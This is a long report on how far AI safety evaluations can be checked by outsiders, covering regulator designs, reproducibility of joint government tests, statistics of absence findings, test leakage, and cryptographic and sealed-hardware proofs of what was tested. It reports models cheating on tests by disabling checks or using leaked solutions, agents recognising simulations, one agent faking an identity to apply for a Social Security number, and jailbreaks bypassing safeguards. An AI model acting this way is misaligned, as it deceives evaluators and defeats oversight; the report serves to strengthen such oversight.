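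Hassabis modelled the industry-funded body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers fund and a federal agency supervises. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for releasing a model in the United States. The body could probably pay enough to recruit the few people who can run such tests. Taylor objects that it would place "the measurement inside the institutions being measured".

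Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare an industry-funded body to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They would still allow industry funding, but would split up the body's work. Money from outside the industry would pay for writing the safety standards, companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. Companies would have to commit funding and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. The body would also decide in advance which findings to publish, which to share only with the developer and which to classify.

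That last rule would address the problem the June instruction exposed, as long as officials could not rewrite the rule after seeing a result. The White House has since moved closer to Hassabis's model. Under an accord with six AI developers, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Congress has been considering a more modest step, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the American centre into law and raise its yearly budget to $20 million. The act would make the centre harder to abolish, but a separate duty to publish would be needed to stop officials from silencing it again.

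## Repeating AI tests: when different testers get the same answer

Publishing an AI test helps outsiders check a government tester's work only if a second tester who runs it gets roughly the same result. Differences between honest testers limit what rechecking can catch. If their scores regularly differ by 20 points, a tester under pressure can move a score by 15 points undetected.

### What both testers must hold fixed

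A test score depends on the tasks and on many choices about how to run them. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes most of these choices. Government testers from nine countries and the European Union wrote it.

| What to hold fixed | How a different choice can change the score |
|---|---|
| Model version, and the company that runs it | Hosting companies may run a compressed copy of a model or limit how much text it can read |
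| Safeguards | A model that refuses a task fails it, even if it has the ability |
| Prompts | Unclear instructions can hide what a model can do |
| Tools | A model that can run programs may solve tasks that it could not solve with text alone |
| Token budget and reasoning effort | A model may run out of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes, before it finishes |
| Sampling settings | A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into each answer |
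| Scoring rule | Human and AI graders often disagree about the same answer |
| Number of attempts | One success in ten tries can count as a pass or as 10 per cent |

A tester who copies every setting will still not get identical answers, even at a temperature of zero, partly because hosting companies process many users' requests together.

Few published results come with enough information to repeat the test. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 results on 5,816 models. In 96.5 per cent of cases, at least one of the few settings needed for a rerun was missing, most often the temperature or the limit on answer length. For 180 combinations of model and test, both the developer and an outsider had published results. The outsiders reported 17 per cent of the basic settings on average, and the developers reported none.

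### When government institutes tested the same models

Members of the international network have run three joint exercises since November 2024. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* quotes a lesson from the earlier ones: "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". The third exercise measured some of these effects.

In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), testers from Britain, Australia and the EU gave two open models 119 hacking tasks. They began with the same settings and changed one at a time. Doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly helped, and removing a single tool made no significant difference. A higher temperature worsened one model's performance but not the other's. These results are fairly reassuring, although more capable models might make better use of a larger budget.

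The number of attempts mattered more. On the easier set of 79 tasks, one model solved 45 on some of its ten attempts and failed them on others, and the other model did the same on 39. A tester who allowed one attempt per task could honestly have reported either success or failure for about half the set.

Another part of the exercise tested in nine languages whether AI agents would leak private information or help with fraud. People and two AI models graded the agents' behaviour. One AI grader disagreed with the people on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The AI graders were usually more lenient, so an institute that relied on them would tend to rate agents as safer than one that relied on people.

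The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea have twice compared their test results. They gave the same office tasks to the same AI agents and counted how often the agents mishandled sensitive data, with each institute using testing software it had built itself. In the first round, Singapore found the three agents fully safe in 57, 36 and 14 per cent of runs, while South Korea found them fully safe in 35, 14 and 3 per cent (Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026)). Both ranked the agents in the same order, but their scores differed by up to 22 percentage points. The institutes attributed the gap to differences in their software and set-up.

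Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, report the second round, which used refined tasks and a different set of models. The institutes agreed on the scoring criteria and used the same AI grader. For the six scenarios that Singapore had designed, with 60 runs per model at each institute, the results were:

| Model | Fully correct, Singapore | Fully correct, Korea | Fully safe, Singapore | Fully safe, Korea |
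|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38% | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| B | 58% | 35% | 100% | 98% |
| C | 50% | 43% | 55% | 48% |

Both institutes found that Model B handled data far more safely than the other models. But Model B was correct more often than the others in Singapore's tests and less often than the others in Korea's. A rule based on whether a model could do the job more than half the time would have produced opposite results in the two countries.

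The institutes deliberately left some differences in place. For example, Singapore's agents talked directly to an AI playing the user, while Korea's had to choose to contact it through a tool. Neither institute reran the other's software, which would have shown whether the software caused the gap. Rerunning the original code is the better way to catch someone who altered a score. Rebuilding the test from its description can also expose a result that depends on a quirk in the code, but a dishonest tester can blame any gap on the rebuild.

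### Developers' scores against outsiders' scores

Only one party had reported a score for 98.2 per cent of the nearly 50,000 combinations of model and test that Reuel and colleagues examined. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 per cent threshold in 94 of 181 groups. Such differences appeared in only 7 per cent of all combinations with more than one reporting party, so the rate of disagreement depends heavily on which scores one treats as comparable.

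Developers rarely rerun their rivals' models. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open models. The developers reran the comparison models under one set-up in eight of the reports, and copied some or all of the comparison scores from elsewhere in 22. Eight reports included a third-party evaluation.

Outsiders who rerun a test usually get a score close to the developer's. *dQwen3.5* (2026) rescored several small models and compared 18 results with the developers' own. The median gap was about two points. On two programming tests the gap was roughly 13 points, because the developers' scripts generated or cleaned up the answers differently. A table of sources in *Rufus-Air* (2026) shows a similar mix. Three companies scored the same Qwen model at 92.9, 90.4 and 89.5 per cent on a mathematics competition. But an OpenAI model scored 58 per cent on a conversation test in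 a report by the chip company Nvidia and 45 per cent on the test owner's leaderboard.

These comparisons may understate the disagreement. The network advises testers to compare early results with the developer's scores and investigate large gaps. This is a sensible way to find bugs, and CAISI did something similar with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But a tester who looks for mistakes only when the scores disagree will agree with the developer more often than a fully independent tester would.

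### How much disagreement chance can explain

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about AI benchmarks, which found that only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a reader cannot tell whether a difference between results is real or due to chance.

Suppose a tester draws 200 tasks at random from a large pool, and a model passes 60 per cent of them. The 95 per cent margin of error is

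1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.068, or about 7 points

The model's pass rate on the whole pool is therefore probably between 53 and 67 per cent. If a second tester draws another 200 tasks, luck affects both scores, and the margin for the difference between them is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.096, or nearly 10 points

One tester could report 55 per cent and the other 64 even if neither made a mistake. Each tester would need about 2,000 tasks to distinguish a 3-point gap from chance, and difficult tests are usually much smaller. Cybench, the harder of the two hacking tests in the joint exercise, has 40 tasks, so the margin of error on a single score would be about 15 points at the same pass rate.

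Testers can reduce this uncertainty by using the same tasks, which leaves only the variation between runs. Singapore and Korea did this with 60 runs each, so chance would rarely have produced a gap of more than 17 points between their scores. The gap for Model B's correctness was 23 points, so the difference in software probably affected the result.

A dishonest tester could hide a small change to a score within these margins, though a change from 90 per cent to 30 would be much harder to hide. Small changes matter most when a rule depends on an exact threshold.

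### Finding a danger and failing to find one

One working demonstration establishes a presence finding, which is a finding that a model can or does do something, such as break into a certain kind of network. An absence finding is a finding that a model cannot or will not do something, and its strength always depends on how hard the tester looked.

Suppose a tester asks a model to break into a simulated network 300 times, and every attempt fails. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is

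(1 − p)³⁰⁰

When p is 1 per cent, this chance is 4.9 per cent. The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. But a rate below 1 per cent can still be dangerous. If the true rate were 0.5 per cent, there would be a 22 per cent chance that all 300 attempts failed, and a criminal who made 1,000 attempts would have a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

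The calculation also applies only to the prompts, tools and token budget used in all 300 attempts. Testers call the search for a better set-up elicitation. A model that never succeeds with a basic set-up might succeed in a third of attempts with the right software. If a second laboratory repeats the original 300 attempts and they all fail again, the upper limit on the success rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but only for the original set-up.

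Some failures have little to do with the model's ability. UK AISI reported that in the joint exercise, the two models ran into faults in the simulated computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the hacking tasks they failed. Two testers using the same faulty computers could get the same wrong result. A weak model can also look safe because it fails before it can do anything unsafe. In the first Singapore–Korea round, Korea could not apply 82 per cent of the safety criteria to the weakest model, because the agent failed before it could have leaked anything. Singapore's figure for the same model was 26 per cent.

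A finding that a model can do something is easier for other testers to confirm than a finding that it can't. If a model has written a working attack, a second tester can read the record or run the attack on the same target, however many attempts failed first. The second tester still needs to check that the success was genuine, because models sometimes cheat by searching for the answers online, disabling the check that would fail them, or using solution files left on the test computer. Testers can also make mistakes, as the British institute did when its hardest cyber range gave the models more access than intended.

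A minister who wants a launch to go ahead wants testers to find no dangerous capability. If a lack of time or tools weakened the test, an outsider who reruns it will get the same result. A government that wanted to exaggerate a danger would need a demonstration, which outsiders could examine. Repeating tests therefore protects least against political pressure to find no danger, which is the pressure AI testers are most likely to face.

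Outsiders can still refute a false absence finding with a single counterexample, but they have to try something the official testers did not.

### Right once and right every time

A claim that a model is reliably safe is also an absence finding, because one failure disproves it. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (*Humanity's First Exam*, 2026) measured how much unreliability a good average score can hide. They gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture of coffee mugs. The questions came in sets of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

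The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent of answers right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers. The five models averaged 86 per cent on this measure. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 7 points on a single try and by 29 points when all 16 answers had to be right.

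If mistakes were spread evenly, a model that was right 97 per cent of the time would get all 16 answers in a set right only 61 per cent of the time. The real figure was higher because a model's mistakes tended to fall on the same questions. The best models also got at least one answer right in every set. A tester could therefore truthfully report 100, 97 or 86 per cent for much the same performance, depending on whether they counted sets with at least one right answer, individual right answers, or sets with all 16 right.

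When a test is run many times, the result to report depends on what the test is meant to show. A test of a dangerous ability should report whether any attempt succeeds, because an attacker who can keep trying needs the model to succeed only once. Safeguards have to work every time, so testers should report whether they ever fail. An institute that wanted to reassure people could instead report the single-try average for both tests, and anyone who reran them would get the same average.

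Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so models should be more reliable on ordinary easy questions. People got 91 per cent of the original questions right. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer some harmless questions, and counting these refusals as errors lowered its score for consistent answers from 67 to 63 per cent.

### Open tests leak and secret tests need trust

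A test is easiest to repeat when all its questions and answers are public, but these can leak into the data that developers use to train later models. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report evidence of such leaks across widely used tests. They recommend keeping some questions under strict access controls, outside the companies that build the models. NIST has started a similar programme that tests models on unseen data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

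Keeping test questions secret prevents leaks, but outsiders then have to trust whoever holds the questions. In December 2024, for example, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a private set of very hard mathematics problems, when earlier models had solved about 2 per cent. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch AI, the research group that made FrontierMath, said OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems, but outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept that promise.

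In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which solved about 10 per cent of the problems. This result could not show whether OpenAI had cheated in its earlier test, because the released model differed from the one in the announcement, OpenAI may have allowed more computing time, and Epoch had changed the set of problems.

A public test can also mislead when the model tested is not the one released. On the public leaderboard LMArena, people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place in April 2025, but Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. When LMArena ranked the version Meta released to the public, it came about thirtieth. More votes would not have revealed the switch. Proving which model a tester ran takes other methods, some of them cryptographic.

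As a compromise, Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest private. Outsiders can read the sample to judge whether the questions are fair, but it is too small to verify the scores closely. It contains only 28 sets of four questions, so the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points for a model that gets 86 per cent of sets consistently right.

For dangerous subjects, an institute could instead share the full test with another government's institute. The questions would stay out of the training data as long as both kept them secret. But each extra holder makes a leak more likely, so this works only for a small number of testers.

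### Models that recognise a test

AI agents can recognise a test even when it is kept secret. Institutes in Singapore and Korea found that earlier tests contained obviously fake details, such as the email address bob@example.com, and that agents tended to assume they were in a simulation. The two institutes therefore used more realistic data and hid the addresses of their test computers. Baek and colleagues still saw agents behave as if they knew they were in a simulation.

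A model that recognises a safety test may behave better because of it, or worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake. In the third joint exercise, an agent created a false identity and used it to apply for a Social Security number, while describing the task as an exercise and warning against doing such things irresponsibly. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven cases in English in which agents seemed aware of the simulation. The number is small, but it includes only cases where the agents stated their suspicion.

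The network's guidance warns that a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, and that researchers are still working out how to measure this. Testers therefore can't rule out recognition by reading the model's written reasoning. Nor can they rule it out by rerunning the test under the same conditions, just as repeating the same laboratory test wouldn't have exposed Volkswagen's cars. They have to compare the model's behaviour across varied conditions.

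When a model can detect that it is being tested, findings about what it can do are more reliable than findings about what it tends to do. A model that breaks into a network during a test has the ability to do so, whether or not it detected the test. But a model that refuses to attack may be refusing because it detected the test, and one that attacks may be doing so because it treats the network as fake. Two testers can therefore agree on what a model did in a recognisable test and still know little about what it would do in ordinary use.

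## Cryptographic and hardware proofs of what was tested and how

Outsiders rarely have the model they would need to repeat a test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models secret, so a second laboratory can only send questions to whatever runs behind the company's website. The model tested may also differ from the one released, as Meta's leaderboard entry for Llama 4 Maverick did. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists changes that a company could make to save money without customers noticing: switching to a smaller or more compressed model, dropping earlier parts of a conversation, or reusing a stored answer to a similar question.

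An outsider therefore needs evidence that the published score came from running a stated test on a particular model, and that customers use that same model. Sealed hardware and cryptography can each provide this evidence without revealing the model's weights. They differ in cost and in whom the outsider must still trust.

### Fixing the model and the test in advance

Both approaches start with a cryptographic commitment, a short published string of characters that fixes a file's contents without revealing them. A hash function computes the string from a file of any size. Changing a single weight in a model produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that gives the same one. Anyone who later obtains the file can hash it and check that the result matches the string the company published. If the file is easy to guess, as a list of ten well-known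 tests would be, the company first needs to add a secret random number to it so that readers can't identify it by hashing likely lists until one matches.

Cryptographic commitments take almost no effort to make. CAISI could have published a fingerprint of its tests for DeepSeek V4 Pro beforehand, which would have created the public record that its choice of tests lacked, without revealing its private questions.

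The order of commitments can also stop a company from preparing its model for the test. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the auditor first states what kind of score it wants. The company then commits to its model before the auditor reveals the questions, so it cannot retrain the model on them without changing the fingerprint. Because the company sees the questions, the auditor can use them only once.

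A commitment does not show that anyone ran the test or reported the score correctly. Showing this requires either hardware that can attest to what it ran or a mathematical proof.

### A test inside a sealed processor

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it ran. The computer's owner can switch it off but is not supposed to be able to read or change what happens inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to test AI models in one, for cases where the company will not show its weights and the auditor will not show its questions:

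1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and the questions.
2. The sealed environment starts from published software. The hardware takes a fingerprint of that software and signs it with a key that belongs to the manufacturer. The signed certificate also contains a new encryption key, made inside the environment.
3. The company and the auditor check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the published software. Each then encrypts its files so that only this environment can open them. The company sends the weights, and the auditor sends the test program and questions.
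4. The environment decrypts the files and takes fingerprints of them. It runs the test in a further closed compartment, so that neither side's code can interfere with the measurements.
5. The test program produces one overall score. The hardware signs a certificate that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model, the test program and the questions.
6. The environment sends the certificate to a public registry and shuts down.
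7. A customer later uses the model through another sealed environment, which downloads the certificate and refuses to run a model with the wrong fingerprint. Each answer comes with a signed record that links it to the customer's question, the model and the test score.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service and tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, XSum has news articles to summarize, and ToxicChat has real user messages, some of which try to provoke offensive replies. The sealed environment had no graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models, so they compressed the model to fit. For comparison, they also ran the compressed model on an ordinary processor and the uncompressed one on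 a GPU.

| | Sealed environment | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to the reference (1 is identical) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the sealed environment and 8 minutes on the GPU. Sealing slowed the model by only about 10 per cent, and most of the delay came from not using a GPU. The sealed test cost about 48 times as much as the GPU test. The headline figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with the ordinary processor. Some newer GPUs can run in a sealed mode, and Schnabl and colleagues expect these to cut the overhead to about five times. But at the time, a sealed environment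 could not span several GPUs, which the largest models need.

The protocol lets a company have a compressed copy tested and then sell the full model, with a certificate that the copy was made from that model. The copy scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the full model did on the GPU, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could read. A compressed copy might also fail at a dangerous task that the full model can do, and the certificate would still be genuine.

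Everyone must trust the maker of the hardware, because whoever holds its signing key could certify a test that never took place. In the prototype, the maker is Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Governments can influence chip makers too. For example, the American government took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel in 2025. Running the same test on hardware from several makers would let readers choose which signature to believe, but it would also give thieves more places to steal the weights from. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to read or disturb supposedly sealed environments, and NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its guarantee, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*.

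The design also does not protect against someone who cuts the network connection. An institute that ran the computer could wait for the score and stop a bad one from reaching the registry. The problem would be partly solved if the registry also recorded the certificate from the second step, because readers would then know that a test had started and could ask why no result had followed.

### Proofs that rely on mathematics

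A zero-knowledge proof establishes, without revealing the secret inputs, that someone did a computation correctly, and it does not depend on any chip maker's honesty. Checking a computation can take far less work than repeating it. For example, most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a company says that table A times table B gives table C. A checker can pick a random list of numbers r, multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and compare the answer with C times r.

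If each table has 4,096 rows and columns, the check takes about 50 million multiplications, while computing C the ordinary way takes about 69 billion. Proof systems calculate with remainders after division by a large prime number. With a prime of about two billion, the chance that a wrong C passes the check is at most about one in two billion. Zero-knowledge systems use related random checks on numbers that the company has committed to but the checker never sees.

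In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used this idea to prove test scores. Their software translates a model into a list of equations that its calculations must satisfy. The company runs the model on each test question and makes a proof that the answer came from the model with the published fingerprint. It can publish all the proofs together, so readers can work out the score themselves. It can also make one further proof of the score alone, which keeps the individual answers private.

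The first proofs were very slow to produce. Each proof for a 250,000-parameter version of nanoGPT, a small language model, took 2,781 seconds and covered a single token. At that rate, proving one-token answers to 500 questions would take 16 days on one machine. Making the proofs also required a 219-gigabyte file. Checking a proof took less than three seconds.

Proofs have since become much faster. Another system from 2024, zkLLM, could handle 13-billion-parameter models. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) presents a proof design for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, but gives timings for only some of its parts. In April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) still described the method as too computationally demanding to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters. That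 judgement was out of date by November, as Solberg (2026) had proved complete runs of a 32-billion-parameter model on one GPU. Solberg's paper, *Sable*, also describes FlashProve, a rival system from Anthropic that works on a model with about 401 billion parameters.

| System | Model | Time to make a proof | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds for one token | Too slow for useful language models |
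| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds | Approximates some of the model's calculations |
| Wang | Parts of DeepSeek-V3 | 204,138 seconds (57 hours) for one multiplication of two tables | No timing for a complete proof |
| Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Does not fully hide the weights |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, of which each token uses about 16 billion parameters | About 9 seconds per 1,024-token passage, in batches of 24 | By default, checks only the token that follows the passage |

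*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists published proving times of roughly 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token. Where researchers also timed the model without a proof, proving took between ten and a thousand times as long. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the systems ran on different machines and proved different things. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a random sample of a model's layers, and reports a single run of this method on a 70-billion-parameter model.

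Solberg's proofs cost 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens at public GPU prices. Proving a test with 200 answers of that length would take about five hours on one GPU and cost about $13, which is cheap for a safety test of a mid-sized model. Hacking tests would take longer and cost more to prove, because a model may read and write millions of tokens in one attempt. At the same rate, proving one attempt with the 2.5-million-token budget from the joint government exercise would take about 16 hours and cost about $39. The proof would cover only what the model wrote. Showing that its attack worked on the simulated network would require a separate proof, or trust in whoever ran the network.

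The gains in speed have also reduced accuracy. Ordinary AI chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work, so the same input can give different answers. Solberg and Anthropic therefore replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and fixed rounding rules. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original about the most likely next token 86 per cent of the time. Its versions of two other models scored within two points of the originals on MMLU and a mathematics test. The proof applies to the whole-number version, so it provides little evidence about the product on sale unless the company sells that version.

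Solberg's system is also unsuitable for secret models as it stands, because about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights. FlashProve hides them. Liang and colleagues also aim to hide them and estimate that a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model would take 131 seconds, but they added up the times of separately measured parts and did not run a complete proof.

### Showing that customers get the tested model

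A company that has proved its test score could still sell a different model from the one tested. The signed record in Attestable Audits guards against this for every answer. Proving every answer mathematically would take a lot of computation, so South and colleagues suggest proving an answer only after a customer or regulator asks. The company must then prove that the model with the published fingerprint could have produced that answer.

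Random challenges reduce the amount of checking needed. If a company uses a weaker model for 5 per cent of its answers, the chance that 59 random challenges all miss the substitution is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent. The challengers have to choose at random from real traffic, and the company must not know in advance which answers they will pick. Otherwise it could handle those requests differently, as Volkswagen programmed its cars to run differently during laboratory tests.

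Song has proposed a system that leaves the company's normal software and rounding unchanged. It records the computation, checks a random sample of steps afterwards and accepts small rounding differences. So far Song has reported this kind of proof mainly for small models, including one that took 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Under the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Song chose these defaults to catch wholesale substitution, such as sending a customer's whole request to a cheaper model, and stricter settings require more computation.

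### What neither method can prove

A government that wants a reassuring result can choose an easy test and still produce a valid proof that it ran that test. South and colleagues acknowledge that a verified evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Bicakci writes that signed hardware records show which model processed which input, but not that it made a good decision. A valid certificate for a cyberattack test would not show that the institute had left out biology, how hard the testers had tried to bring out a dangerous ability, or whether the model had recognised the test.

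Anyone relying on an audit must also trust its scoring. In the Attestable Audits prototype, a small AI model classified which replies were toxic. Including the grader among the committed files proves which grader the tester used, but the grader may still be wrong. In the joint government exercise, the AI graders' judgments often differed from people's.

Finally, a commitment covers only the model the company chose to commit to. A company could submit a weak version for testing, sell that version, pass every challenge from customers, and keep a much stronger one for its own staff. The leading laboratories have stronger models than they release. Ruling out an undeclared model would require an account of how the company has used its chips.

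### Checking declared training

Some laws depend on how much computing a company used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each training token. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over. The finished model is the same size in both cases, so an outsider who knows its size still has to take the company's word for the amount of data.

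Researchers have demonstrated mathematical proofs of training only for small models. Liang and colleagues review the main attempts. One system, Kaizen, took 882 seconds to prove a single training step of an image model with 10 million parameters, so proving 10,000 steps would take about 100 days. Another system took 100 hours to prove that the training of a model with 41,000 parameters had followed a privacy rule. Large language models have thousands of times more parameters than either, and their training takes many more steps.

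An auditor could also repeat the training. In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh controlled rounding closely enough to reproduce the training of a GPT-2 model exactly on different types of GPU. An auditor who used their method would need the training data and about as much computing power as the company used. Checking a few randomly chosen stretches of the training would take less computing power. The company would commit to copies of the model saved during training, and the auditor would start from one copy and check whether training on the declared data produced the next. Researchers have tried this on small models too, and others have found ways to fool early versions of it.

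Checks on the chips remain a proposal. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit suggested that AI chips should occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they are working on. Inspectors would visit data centres, read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the company to match each one to a declared training run. If a hidden run used 1 per cent of a company's chips throughout, a sample of about 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those chips, by the same arithmetic as in the ballot audits. But the inspectors would need a complete list of the company's chips, including any it rents abroad, and the chip maker would have to build the recording function into the chips.

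Proving which data a company trained on is just as far off. A proof could have helped settle whether OpenAI trained o3 on FrontierMath's problems, but only if it had covered the entire training run. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) list checks on training data and on the use of computing power among the field's unsolved problems, and warn that many of the tools they discuss are hypothetical.

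### Who uses these methods today

No government testing body is known to use sealed hardware or zero-knowledge proofs in its routine evaluations of AI models. Readers have to trust the American and British institutes' account of which model they tested, unless anyone can download the model.

Companies have gone further with sealed hardware, mostly to protect data and weights. Microsoft sells access to AI models that run in sealed environments, and Bicakci reports that customers can check which model and software versions Microsoft has approved. Apple uses a related design for the servers that handle AI requests from its phones. Anthropic published a plan for sealed processing with the security firm Pattern Labs in June 2025, but called it "just a sketch". These arrangements could show that a company is running a particular model, but they do not by themselves connect that model to a safety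 test.

FlashProve shows that Anthropic, a leading laboratory, has built a working zero-knowledge system, but the company demonstrated it on a model from Meta, not on Claude. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a June 2026 survey, calls such systems early-stage infrastructure, too slow to replace ordinary high-volume services. According to noze, the evidence a company can in practice show an auditor today is a log of requests and answers. The company or its cloud provider keeps that log, and on Amazon's Bedrock service logging is off by default.

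Companies' existing hardware is another obstacle. Song points out that checks designed for sealed GPUs do not extend to Google's and Amazon's own AI chips, which run Gemini and much of Claude. A regulator that required sealed tests of those models would need these companies to build sealing into their chips, and would then have to trust Google's signature on a test of its own model.

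## Which AI safety checks can be trusted whoever carries them out

Anyone can confirm a computer-checked mathematical proof with free software, even if the company that published it has every reason to exaggerate. Nobody outside a company can confirm its promise that thieves will not copy its model. Most safety checks fall between these extremes, and five questions help to sort them:

- Can outsiders identify the model, so that they know the tester examined the one the public uses?
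- Can a rival repeat the check?
- Is the scoring free of judgement?
- Does the finding hold if the tester wanted the opposite? A tester who hopes that a model is harmless cannot explain away a working attack, but can easily stop looking before finding one.
- Would anyone notice if the tester withheld the result?

A check is strong here if outsiders can repeat it today without special permission and the tester's wishes cannot change the result. It is conditional if repeating it takes access or money that only a few outsiders have. It is weak if no outsider can yet repeat it, or if the result depends on the tester's effort, interpretation or values.

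| Check | Model identified? | Rival can repeat it? | Scoring free of judgement? | Holds if the tester wanted the opposite? | Withholding noticed? | Placing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Strong |
| Working exploit or jailbreak | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Strong |
| Public benchmark on an open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Others can run it | Strong |
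| Score on a closed model | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Partly | No | Conditional |
| Success on a private cyber range | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Conditional |
| Randomised trial with human users | Yes | At great cost | Mostly | Mostly | If publicly registered | Conditional |
| Declared training compute | No | No | Yes | No | No | Weak |
| Security of model weights | Not needed | No | Partly | No | No | Weak |
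| Absence finding on a dangerous capability | Partly | Partly | Mostly | No | No | Weak |
| Test of a model's honesty or motives | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Weak |
| Incident reporting | Partly | No | Partly | Admissions only | If outsiders were affected | Weak |
| Compliance with a company's own safety framework | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Weak |
| Judgement that a risk is acceptable | Partly | No | No | No | The release reveals it | Weak |

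Even strong checks usually offer no protection against an order to stop publishing, because a proof or an exploit convinces people only once they see it. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can run the tests themselves if the results are withheld.

### Proofs, exploits and open models

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Taylor points out that anyone can download the machine-checkable proofs and verify them in minutes. Readers still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the announced result, and they cannot tell from the proof how much help the model had. Proofs have a narrow use in AI safety. A buyer could ask for a proof that AI-written software meets a precise specification, but nobody knows how to write one for the requirement "will not help a terrorist".

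An exploit is a program that uses a software flaw to break into a computer. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), OpenAI's model found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working exploits for them. The software's makers can run the exploits to check that they work, but would need the record of the test to know whether a person helped the model. The public has to wait until the flaws are fixed before it can check the exploits.

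Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, are easier to check because anyone with access to the product can try one. One large competition produced over 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 deployed AI systems, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

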